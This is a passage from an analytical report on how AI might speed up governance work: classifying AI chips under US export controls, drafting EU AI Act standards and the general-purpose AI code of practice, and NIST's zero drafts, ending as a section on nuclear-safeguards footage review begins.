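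The EU uses the same two quantities with partly different thresholds. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), EU controls cover chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, and data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 5 would meet neither set of thresholds, but 3A090.a would cover it in the United States. A model that confused the two lists could do every calculation correctly and still misclassify the chip.

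### What Claude did in the IAPS test

*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes a small test of a language model on this task. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave Claude Opus 4.8 some example items and one tool, for looking up the Code of Federal Regulations. The researchers then read its answers to look for patterns.

Claude navigated the regulations well. For one item, it combined an entry on the control list with a definition in another part of the rules. It also identified an item from a physical description of some of its components, and it converted units accurately. It recognised a board carrying Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI accelerator from a picture alone. It identified a chip-making machine from the manufacturer and a model name that the researcher had mistyped, apparently without searching the web.

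The lookup tool matters because the rules change. In November 2026 BIS removed entry 4E091, which covered the weights of AI models, and two of the licence exceptions in the 2025 text of 3A090. A model that answered from memory could still cite any of these.

Claude also used hints in the questions. In one case, its answer mentioned that the figures in the item's description matched the thresholds in a particular ECCN. A real request may contain a long datasheet in which most of the numbers are irrelevant, so the relevant ones have to be found first. IAPS therefore recommends testing models on real BIS data, or at least on descriptions with a lot of irrelevant information.

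The researchers chose a few items to see whether the model could do the task at all, so the test gives no accuracy rate, and one calculated from it would mean little. Even if the model had classified ten randomly chosen requests correctly, that would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 26%. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, BIS would need the model to classify about 300 random requests without a mistake.

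### A measured result from 50 research projects

Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues did measure accuracy in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, but with much older models and on a different question. They asked ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 whether British research projects needed export-control review, and compared the answers with those of a compliance officer at the University of Liverpool.

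Over five wordings of the question, ChatGPT-4o agreed with the officer 73.5% of the time on average, and 73.0% when it was also given the UK's control list. These percentages correspond to 158 and 157 correct answers out of 215, or five answers for each of 43 projects, which suggests that the team scored 43 of its 50 projects and left out the seven it had marked as ambiguous. Changing the wording alone moved ChatGPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7 percentage points and LLaMA's by almost 12.

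This result is weak evidence of how well Opus 4.8 would assign ECCNs. A research abstract may not show what will leave the country, and with 43 projects the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. But the result does suggest that giving a model the rules isn't always enough, at least for a model of that generation.

Better tests of export-control classification would require better data. US customs officials publish their rulings on tariff codes in a searchable database, so researchers can test models on real decisions. Alotaibi and colleagues found no comparable labelled datasets for export control.

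### Is checking as slow as classifying?

IAPS argues that human review would cancel out the labour saved by using a model. No errors are acceptable, so someone must check every answer unless the model never errs, and checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. A model is therefore useful only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer working without it.

IAPS assumes that checking the model's classification takes as long as classifying the item by hand, so *c* = 1 in the first section's formula for human time, c + (1 − q). With a model that is right 90% of the time, officers would then need 1.1 times as long as they do now.

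The conclusion is already less strict than the first premise, because a model as reliable as an officer would still make errors if officers do. IAPS doesn't say how often officers make errors, but BIS could estimate a minimum for this rate by giving the same requests to two officers separately. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagreed on 6% of requests, their average error rate would be at least 3%. Alotaibi and colleagues say that manual screening leads to inconsistent interpretations, but they don't quantify this.

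Insisting on zero errors makes more sense for answers that are too lenient than for those that are too strict. An overly strict answer may delay an exporter or lose it a sale, while an overly lenient one may let a controlled item leave without a licence.

The second premise holds for only some answers. If a model classifies the H200 under 3A090.a.1 and cites the paragraph and the datasheet line it used, an officer can confirm the calculation in a few minutes. Finding the right entry for an unfamiliar product could take her much longer. But if the model answers "EAR99", she has to confirm that no entry on the list describes the item. The model could list the closest entries and explain why each one doesn't apply, but that wouldn't help her find an entry it had overlooked.

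Suppose that 60% of answers name an entry and take a fifth of the original time to check, while the other 40% are negative and take nine-tenths. The average checking cost is then

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

With 90% of answers correct, the human time falls to 0.48 + 0.1 = 0.58 of what it was, and officers work about 1.7 times as fast. These figures are invented, but they show that IAPS's conclusion depends heavily on c, which BIS could measure by timing its officers. The gain would be smaller if officers also had to guard against convincing but misleading citations, such as a paragraph that fits the item when a note further down exempts it.

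BIS could save more time by running the model twice on each request and having an officer check only the cases where the answers differ. Suppose each run gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong. If the errors are independent, and two wrong answers match half the time, the runs agree on 815 requests and only five of those are wrong, or 0.6%. But suppose 50 of each run's errors come from passages the model misreads in the same way every time. The runs then agree on about 904 requests, of which about 51 are wrong, or 5.7%. Officers would have fewer requests to review, but nearly all the repeated misreadings would go unchecked.

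The other way is to have the model flag uncertain cases. This worked badly in the Liverpool experiment. With the original wording, ChatGPT-4o never answered "maybe" before it had the control list and did so for only 2% of projects afterwards. Yet across the other wordings, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. LLaMA-3.3 answered "maybe" for 55% of projects without the list and 8% with it. Newer models may estimate their own uncertainty better, but BIS would have to test this before relying on it.

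All these methods are likely to work best on common products, for which BIS needs them least. As IAPS points out, officers have already reviewed those products many times and settled their classification, so the items that still need work are rarer or more ambiguous. If a model correctly classified 99% of familiar items and 70% of the rest, it would score 96% on a test set in which 90% of the items were familiar, but its accuracy on the items BIS needs help with would be 70%.

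### What a pilot would involve

IAPS recommends that BIS run a pilot. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets extra requirements, such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight, for federal agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. According to IAPS, commodity classification would ordinarily count as high-impact, but the memorandum lets agencies exempt pilot programmes. BIS would need certification from the Commerce Department's Chief AI Officer to use this exemption. The exemption covers only the pilot, so BIS would have to meet the extra requirements before using the model routinely.

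Confidentiality limits the choice of model. Export licence information is Controlled Unclassified Information, a category of government data that isn't secret but needs protection. IAPS suggests ChatGPT Enterprise, which is available at the "Moderate" level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services. IAPS also advises BIS to look at other suppliers. Its own tests used Claude, so the results may not carry over to the model BIS chooses.

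Unlike outside researchers, BIS can use its own past classifications as an answer key. A program could then score every attempt, as in the alignment experiments where Chen and colleagues' agents did best. Officers would first have to remove decisions based on rules that have since changed and recheck cases where the model's answer differed from the original classification, since the original might be wrong.

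Faster licensing is one of IAPS's main reasons for the pilot, but classification may be a small part of the delay. Applicants for a licence to export AI chips already have to state the chips' TPP, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade regulations. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025. If classification took two of those days, doing it instantly would still leave 60. IAPS also values the pilot as practice, because classification is a cheap, well-defined task on which BIS staff could learn to build AI tools for harder work in licensing and enforcement.

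## The European AI standards and the search for agreement

The European standards on AI need agreement among companies, researchers, consumer groups, trade unions and the standards bodies of 34 countries, whereas a BIS officer can classify a chip without its maker's agreement. If governance is slow mainly because people have to agree, that should be clearer here than in the earlier cases.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks such a product breaks the law has to prove it. The AI Act relies on these standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. For example, the Act requires these systems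 to be accurate and robust, but it leaves most of the detail on how to test them to the standards.

### From request to citation

The normal procedure has seven steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission lists the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards organisations.
2. **Draft.** A working group writes the text. The groups for AI belong to a joint committee called JTC 21.
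3. **Comments.** Other committee members comment on the draft, and the experts hold meetings to settle the comments.
4. **Public enquiry.** National standards bodies open the draft to comments from anyone in their country, including people outside those bodies.
5. **Vote.** The national bodies vote on the final text.
6. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and the request.
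7. **Citation.** The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal. EU member states and the European Parliament can still object afterwards.

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards body. In reply to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration, the European Commission says seven of its officials are registered with the committee as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but don't write the standards or vote. Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups. The small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for three of the main standards.

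ISO/IEC Guide 2, the vocabulary that European and international standards bodies share, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, so one expert can't block a standard by continuing to object, but a whole industry or several national delegations probably can if the issue is substantial.

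### How the deadline moved

CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, over a year before the AI Act was final. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a short history of the work that the committee's secretariat gave EU governments, puts the original deadline at April 2025. Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* gives August 2025 as the scheduled date and reports that CEN-CENELEC already expected the work to continue into 2026.

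In mid-2025 the Commission replaced its request and moved the deadline to August 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin that month, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if the committee had met the new deadline. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later reported that several standards would arrive only by April 2027.

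The table shows how far the main drafts had come by December 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC, the European trade union confederation, leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness.

| Standard | State in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | Experts finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft |
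| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Editing team restarted, enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Extensive redrafting after a review by the Commission |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts expected around the end of the year |

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, appears to have completed the whole procedure by November 2026. It sets out how providers of high-risk AI should organise their work to meet the Act's requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard took legal effect.

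The delay also changed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The resulting "Omnibus" law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties so that standards could be ready. According to Mondaq, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU laws. The first group was delayed by 16 months and the second by a year.

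Even the new dates leave companies little time. EN 18286 took four months to get from approval to legal effect. If CEN and CENELEC approve another standard in April 2027 and it takes as long to gain legal effect, companies will have less than four months to apply it before December.

### How much of the time went on writing

EN 18286 gives the best estimate of how long each part of the procedure takes, because its dates cover every step. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes the internal ballot in June 2025 that ends the first phase below. The enquiry and approval dates come from CEN's *prEN 18286*, ETUC, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

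| Phase | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to the first committee ballot | May 2023 to June 2025 | 25 |
| Settling the committee's comments | June to October 2025 | 4.5 |
| Public enquiry | October 2025 to January 2026 | 3 |
| Settling the enquiry comments and approving the text | January to June 2026 | 4.5 |
| Publication, assessment and citation | June to October 2026 | 4 |

The whole process took 41 months, and a complete draft existed for the last 16 (about 39% of the total). Comments, votes and other procedure took at least that share, because the first 25 months also included meetings and disputes.

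Writing can't have filled all of those 25 months. The AI Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, so the experts had a final legal text for only 11 of them. The Commission also had to decide whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could be used instead, and decided against it, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. Settling comments does, however, involve some rewriting.

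With *p* as the share of time that went on writing and technical analysis, Amdahl's law gives the effect of AI doing that work ten times faster:

| Assumption about writing | p | New total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the first 25 months | 15% | 35 months | 1.2 times |
| Half of them, and a quarter of the nine months of settling comments | 36% | 28 months | 1.5 times |
| All of them, and a quarter of the nine months | 66% | 17 months | 2.5 times |

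The middle assumption seems the most plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody seems to have recorded how the experts spent their time. The share of time spent writing may also differ between standards. It may be lower for EN 18286 than for a standard on bias or cybersecurity, because EN 18286 could borrow from earlier standards on quality management.

Faster writing could have saved about 13 months, a speed-up of 1.5 times, even if most of the procedure had stayed as slow as before. CEN and CENELEC could then have approved EN 18286 in May 2025, a month after the original deadline, instead of in June 2026.

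The gain isn't necessarily larger when measured in working hours, because a meeting to settle comments takes up the time of everyone in the room. A three-hour meeting of 20 experts takes 60 working hours, which is more than many people would need to write a few pages.

### Six drafts for a small group

In October 2025 the standards organisations themselves tried to speed up the drafting. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an "exceptional" package of measures that their technical boards adopted to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the committee. The group would finish each draft and send it to the responsible working group for information and final comments, and the draft would then go to public enquiry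 as usual.

The boards also decided that if the result of an enquiry was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote at the end of the procedure. The committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

According to the law firm CMS, several committee members objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. An expert who had spent two years arguing over a draft might now see it only when it was nearly finished. If the vote was also skipped, her objection might not be addressed until a second edition, while companies built their products around the first. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups could still comment and that the enquiry would remain open to everybody.

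In December, ETUC reported that work was speeding up significantly on two standards, one covering logging, transparency and human oversight and the other covering accuracy and robustness. The committee also set strict time limits for settling comments. But if CADE's date of April 2027 is right, several standards will still miss the target by at least three months.

This is only weak evidence that faster drafting doesn't produce faster standards. CEN and CENELEC didn't name the six drafts in their announcement, so some of the late standards may not be among the six. Nobody knows how late the six would have been without the small group. The boards also changed several things at once, so it's hard to tell what effect each change had.

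The boards seem to have believed that the existing experts knew enough to finish the drafts if fewer people took part in the writing. The small group consisted of people already working on the standards, so it brought in no new knowledge, but it reduced the number of people who had to agree on each sentence before a draft could move on.

EN 18286 provides some support for that belief, although it wasn't one of the most delayed drafts. It entered its enquiry seven weeks late but received formal approval on 11 June 2026, nearly six months before the due date of 2 December in CEN's catalogue. The catalogue doesn't show whether the national bodies skipped the vote, but shorter procedures are a more likely explanation than faster writing, because the draft was already complete.

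### Is it disagreement or missing knowledge?

The people involved disagree about why the standards are late. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed most of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. Two months earlier, the committee's secretariat had given a broader explanation, saying that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard.

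The committee's size probably makes each of these problems worse. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods, participation and governance. About 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting alone. Newcomers have to learn how to turn a concern into a precise requirement, and everyone else has to deal with their comments in the meantime.

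The Commission's demands also added work. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. These are sensible demands for a text with legal effects, but they are hard to meet when researchers don't yet agree on a good test.

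Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that in a survey of the committee, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and universities or were independent. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because the Commission holds no official figures on the experts' employers, and the complaint also asked for consultants to disclose their clients. A count of experts is also weak evidence of who has the time to write the text. The complaint is mainly about fairness and transparency, and company influence could speed up a standard as easily as delay it.

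These causes fall roughly into two groups. AI could help a great deal if the experts lack technical knowledge, because it could supply that knowledge, but much less if they know enough and want different things.

The order in which the standards are advancing favours the first explanation. All of them go through the same committee under the same rules. The first one finished covers quality management, for which companies already had models such as ISO 9001. The drafts on datasets and bias were still at an early stage in December 2025, and ETUC reported that the one on datasets needed more contributions. Both drafts need measurements that nobody has settled on, such as a measure of whether a dataset represents the people a system will assess. Smith similarly says that the Commission has asked for standards in areas with no state of the art.

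Risk management is the main exception. Organisations have managed risks for a long time, yet the risk management draft still attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. Smith also mentions the European standard for cement, whose revision has taken over a decade. A lack of knowledge about cement is unlikely to explain most of that delay.

The Commission produced its guidelines on training compute quickly, which also suggests that the need for consensus slowed the high-risk standards. Training compute was a new and technical subject too, but the Commission only had to consult people and didn't need their consent. The guidelines are narrower than the standards and don't give anyone a presumption of conformity, so the comparison exaggerates how much delay the need for consensus causes.

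The two explanations overlap because missing knowledge often leads to disagreement. Suppose one expert wants a hiring system tested on 500 job applications and another wants 5,000. If the aim is to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about one percentage point, 500 applications are too few, because the margin of error is about 2.6 points, compared with about 0.8 for 5,000. Once both experts know this, much of their dispute disappears. They may still disagree about whether that precision is worth the cost, and a company that has to pay for the test may answer differently from a trade union whose members the system will affect.

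AI research agents could settle many questions of the first kind. An agent could apply five proposed measures of bias to a hundred datasets and report when they give conflicting results. It could also check whether a robustness test predicts failures in use. This is close to the benchmark-driven alignment work that agents already do well, if people first agree on what the test should predict. I expect such work to help most with the standards on bias, datasets and robustness, and least with risk management.

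### What AI could do with 400 comments

AI could also shorten some of the consensus work. Suppose a working group meets for three hours a week and spends ten minutes on each of 400 comments. It needs about 67 hours, or 22 weeks, to get through them. If a language model groups the duplicates and finds the comments that concern only wording, and the group's secretary can then settle a third of the 400 comments outside the meetings, the group finishes in about 15 weeks. The experts spend less time in meetings even though the model resolves no real disagreement.

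Other tasks consist largely of comparing texts:

- JTC 21 has a forum that looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across its standards. A model could compare every pair of drafts and quote the clauses that seem to conflict.
- Each harmonised standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. A model could draft the annex and list any legal requirement that no clause covers.
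- A model could apply the Commission's checklist to each new version, so that the experts learn of a vague requirement within minutes instead of at the next official review.

Checking these outputs should be fairly quick, because an expert can read the two clauses the model has put side by side. Finding a contradiction that the model missed takes much longer. But the committee's experts and the Commission would still review the drafts, so a missed contradiction would leave them no worse off than now, unless relying on the model made them read less carefully.

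A model could also collect the reasons behind two opposing comments and propose a compromise wording that meets both, which might save a round of meetings. But both sides might also accept a vague sentence that each reads differently, and the Commission's checklist exists partly to keep such sentences out. The experts would have to confirm that they had agreed on the same thing.

There appears to be no public evidence that JTC 21 uses AI for any of these tasks. Individual experts may well use chatbots to draft text or comments without announcing it. Confidentiality is one obstacle to using AI openly, since under CEN and CENELEC's rules working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in their work. The committee would probably need a system that keeps drafts private, and its members would have to accept a model-written summary of their objections.

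AI could also make the work slower. Anyone in a member country can comment during a public enquiry, and a language model can produce 50 plausible comments on a draft in a few minutes. If AI halves the time the committee spends on each comment but three times as many arrive, the committee needs 1.5 times as long. The secretariat has already asked national bodies to send only high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus. Those bodies could use AI to merge similar comments before they reach JTC 21, although a company or campaign group might then complain that the merged version left out its point.

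Better evidence on this would require access to the committee's records. In November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If CEN and CENELEC published old drafts with the comments and the committee's responses, researchers could test how well a model sorts comments and finds contradictions. They could also measure how many disputes were about facts.

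## NIST's zero drafts and the EU code of practice

The experts who wrote the European AI standards had to agree on the text as they wrote it. Two other projects separate the writing from the agreement. In the United States, NIST writes a nearly complete "zero draft" before a standards committee starts work. In the EU, a small group of experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and companies then chose whether to sign it.

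The EU experts finished the code of practice in just over nine months, probably because they didn't need everyone's consent. NIST doesn't need everyone's consent for its zero drafts either, but it has been much slower, so AI could probably save more time at NIST.

### How NIST makes a zero draft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, launched its AI Standards Zero Drafts project in March 2025. According to NIST, people who work with AI standards kept raising two problems. They need standards quickly, and the standards need input from many people who don't usually take part in writing them. Solving both at once is hard, because a larger group usually takes longer to agree. NIST therefore collects opinions informally and writes a detailed "zero draft" itself, in five steps:

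1. **Topic choice.** NIST offered four topics and, after hearing from the public, chose two: the testing of AI systems, and the documentation of AI models and datasets.
2. **Outline.** It published an outline on testing in July 2025 and one on documentation that September.
3. **Public input.** Comments on the outlines were due by 12 September and 17 October 2025. Other organisations could also host listening sessions.
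4. **Draft.** In July 2026 NIST published its first full draft, on documentation, and took comments until 16 September.
5. **Submission.** NIST will send the final text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. SC 42 writes AI standards for ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. If both committees accept the proposal, the usual search for consensus begins.

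By November 2026 NIST appeared to have published no revised draft and submitted nothing to INCITS/AI. The project on testing still seemed to be at the outline stage.

The July draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) gives templates for the documentation developers publish about their models and datasets. Each field is required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on the circumstances. For example, a short description of the model is required, while evaluation results are only recommended. The draft follows ISO and IEC's wording, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a committee would not have to convert the wording. It still lacks an introduction and a bibliography.

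NIST left out the documentation of whole AI systems because it considers practice there less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the advocacy group's objection that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. The group also says it found several research frameworks for documenting systems, whereas NIST sees too little literature to build on. A language model could collect and compare those frameworks in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to decide whether they are mature enough to standardise.

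### Language models in the drafting

NIST doesn't mention language models as drafting tools in its descriptions of the process, although its staff may use them. In the July draft, however, it asks commenters to disclose any use of AI assistants and to offer advice beyond what an assistant could easily supply.

Simpler automation could help NIST keep its templates up to date. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) compares NIST's documentation templates with 1.58 million model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It uses software that counts words and matches headings. If many developers reported something that the templates omitted, NIST could consider adding it without holding another workshop.

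This method finds common practice, which may not be good practice. About a third of the 2.3 million models on the site had no description. Developers may leave a field out because it is useless or because they prefer not to disclose the answer, and a word count can't show which.

The zero-draft stage is a convenient place to use language models because submissions to NIST become part of the public record, so staff can have a model sort them without revealing anything confidential. A formal committee such as JTC 21 has less freedom because its working documents are confidential. Standards organisations such as ISO and BSI, the British national body, also sell their standards and hold the copyright in them, so a committee might need permission to give a model the existing standards that a new one must fit. It would also have to make sure that the model's text did not copy somebody else's.

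A private system with licensed documents could solve much of this. NIST's draft guide on using AI to assess cybersecurity recommends similar precautions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. The guide advises users to check how a tool stores their data and whether it trains on that data, and to always have qualified staff review the output before the organisation relies on it. It is written for organisations assessing their own security, but the advice would suit a standards committee too.

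### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The EU's code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation.

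The dates below come from the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024) and its later announcements of the three drafts and the final code.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend an online opening meeting |
| 14 November 2024 | The Commission publishes the experts' first draft |
| Week of 18 November 2024 | The working groups discuss it with the chairs, who then write a second draft |
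| 30 March 2025 | Written comments on the third draft close |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives the final code |

The EU code of practice took 283 days to produce. The working groups missed their original April 2025 deadline, but the code still appeared three weeks before the rules took effect. EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, took 41 months.

Writing the first draft took at most 45 of the 283 days, so if AI had produced it instantly, the process would have been only about 1.2 times as fast (283/238). AI could also have helped with the later drafts, but much of that time went to meetings and waiting for comments.

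Sorting the submissions by machine would not have saved much time either. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports nearly 430 submissions before the first draft. At half an hour each, reading them would take 215 hours, or about 17 hours for each of the 13 experts who wrote the code. The experts probably spent longer deciding which of the conflicting requests to accept.

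A process with many participants evidently doesn't have to be slow. About a thousand people took part in the code's drafting process, but only as advisers. The chairs could reject a suggestion and move on, whereas a standards committee has to try to reconcile sustained objections.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of consensus, because the code has less legal force than a harmonised standard and can leave more to interpretation. The code also had a fixed deadline, set by the date the law would apply. But EN 18286 had a deadline too, and was finished more than a year late.

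The Commission used a similar method for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code* reports that six experts wrote it with input from more than 180 stakeholders. The final text came about six months after the first draft, which was published in December 2025. The same stage took nearly eight months for the code for general-purpose models, which had more than five times as many participants.

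Consultation still changed the labelling code. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026) lists several measures that were mandatory in the first draft and optional in the final version. One was forensic detection, which is meant to recognise AI-generated content from the content itself. According to the final code, it is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. A language model with access to the research might have flagged that problem before the experts published the first draft.

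### What a signature is worth

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the code for general-purpose models by early August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta publicly refused on 18 July, as the law firm UGGC Avocats describes in *AI Act: A Look Back At The Controversial Publication Of The First General-purpose AI Code Of Practice*.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice, but the code went ahead. In a standards committee, an objection from Meta and a few allies might have delayed the text for months. The drawback of going ahead without Meta is that the code doesn't bind it, although the AI Act does.

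Andrews writes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signing the code brings a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. UGGC Avocats goes further, writing that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance. The AI Act, however, reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards and lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists. If the AI Office doubts a signatory's compliance, the company can point to the code, but the office doesn't presume that the company has complied.

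In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models. Just before that, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

### The questions left for later

The experts finished quickly partly because they left details for others to settle. A taskforce of signatories and AI Office staff has continued to work on those details. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, it discussed how developers should monitor models after release and what they should tell copyright holders about the software that collects training data from websites. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) describes such meetings as filling the gaps between the Commission's big announcements.

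In October 2026, more than 15 months after the code was finished, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret just one of the code's commitments. Commitment 8 requires a developer to decide who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that the process works. The report analyses the commitment's wording, purpose and related law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist.

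A language model could draft much of such an analysis in a day. Before publication, it could also have listed the phrases in the code that two companies might interpret differently. The chairs might still have left some of these phrases vague, either to let companies of different sizes comply in different ways or because fewer companies would have signed a precise version. Harmonised standards need interpretation too, so some of this work would have been needed even after a slower process.

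### Does a ready draft speed up a standard?

NIST doesn't yet know whether its zero-draft process saves time. Dunietz, who leads the project, says in the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that his team is "excited to see whether" the process can speed up and broaden standards work.

The pilot has already used up much of the time it could save. The European standard EN 18286 took 41 months: 25 to reach a complete draft and 16 more to finish. Without the pilot, SC 42 might need as long for a documentation standard. NIST had spent 20 months on the pilot by November 2026. If SC 42 accepted NIST's draft unchanged that month and then took 16 months to finish, the total would be 36 months. If the committee first spent six months reworking the draft, the total would be 42 months, and the pilot would have saved no time.

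SC 42 will probably rework NIST's draft. NIST expects its drafts to change during the formal process, where it will be only one of many participants. People who weren't part of NIST's consultation, including delegates from other countries, will have their own objections. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, though, because SC 42 might not have started on the subject in March 2025, and a second zero draft should take less time than the first.

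AI could help most during the nine months between the end of the consultation on the documentation outline and the first draft. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026, shows that staff were still turning the outlines into text five months after that consultation closed. Some of the delay may have come from other duties or the long government shutdown. But the EU's experts wrote their first draft in 45 days, and NIST already had a detailed outline. If AI had helped NIST finish in one month instead of nine, the preparation would have taken 12 months instead of 20. SC 42 could then spend a year reworking the text and still finish in slightly under 41 months.

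### More proposals and more comments

If AI makes it easier for NIST to draft standards, it does the same for everyone else. A company could send a committee a complete standard written to match its own products. Committees already have to deal with weak proposals. In its March presentation, NIST encourages Americans to form coalitions "to push back on ill-founded work".

Suppose a committee has 200 meeting hours a year. It spends 5 hours judging each proposal and 50 hours on each project it accepts. With 8 proposals, it has 160 hours left, enough for 3.2 projects. If ready drafts cut the work on each project to 30 hours, it can complete 5.3. But if the number of proposals also triples to 24, only 80 hours remain, enough for 2.7 projects, which is fewer than the committee could complete without the drafts.

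There is little evidence yet that this is happening. NIST chose its topics partly to avoid overlap with existing projects. Even so, in August 2026, while its zero draft on testing was still unfinished, it published a separate draft on evaluating AI, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. The two may complement each other, but anyone interested in AI testing now has to follow both.

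Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 responses to a concept paper on how to identify AI agents. NIST published the paper in February and the resulting principles in late October. The count doesn't show how many people used AI to write their responses, or how many would have responded without it. NIST asked commenters on its documentation draft to disclose their use of AI, so it could begin to find out there. It could then compare how often comments with and without disclosed AI use led to changes in the text, although some people will have used AI without disclosing it.

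## Automated review of surveillance footage in nuclear safeguards

Standards and codes of practice achieve little unless somebody checks that people follow them. Nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work around the world, and the European Commission's Euratom inspectors work within the EU. Both use cameras to record what happens in nuclear plants between visits.

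Software can now pick out the few moments in months of footage that an inspector should review. Inspectors still decide what those moments mean, but they increasingly rely on software to rule out the rest. An agreement on AI could use some of these methods, although a camera shows much less about what a chip is doing than about where a container of spent fuel is going.

### What inspectors look for

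Spent fuel contains plutonium, which a country could extract for weapons. Plant operators cool the fuel in a pond, usually for several years, then load it into heavy containers called casks and take it to dry storage. Someone who wanted the plutonium could divert a cask on the way.

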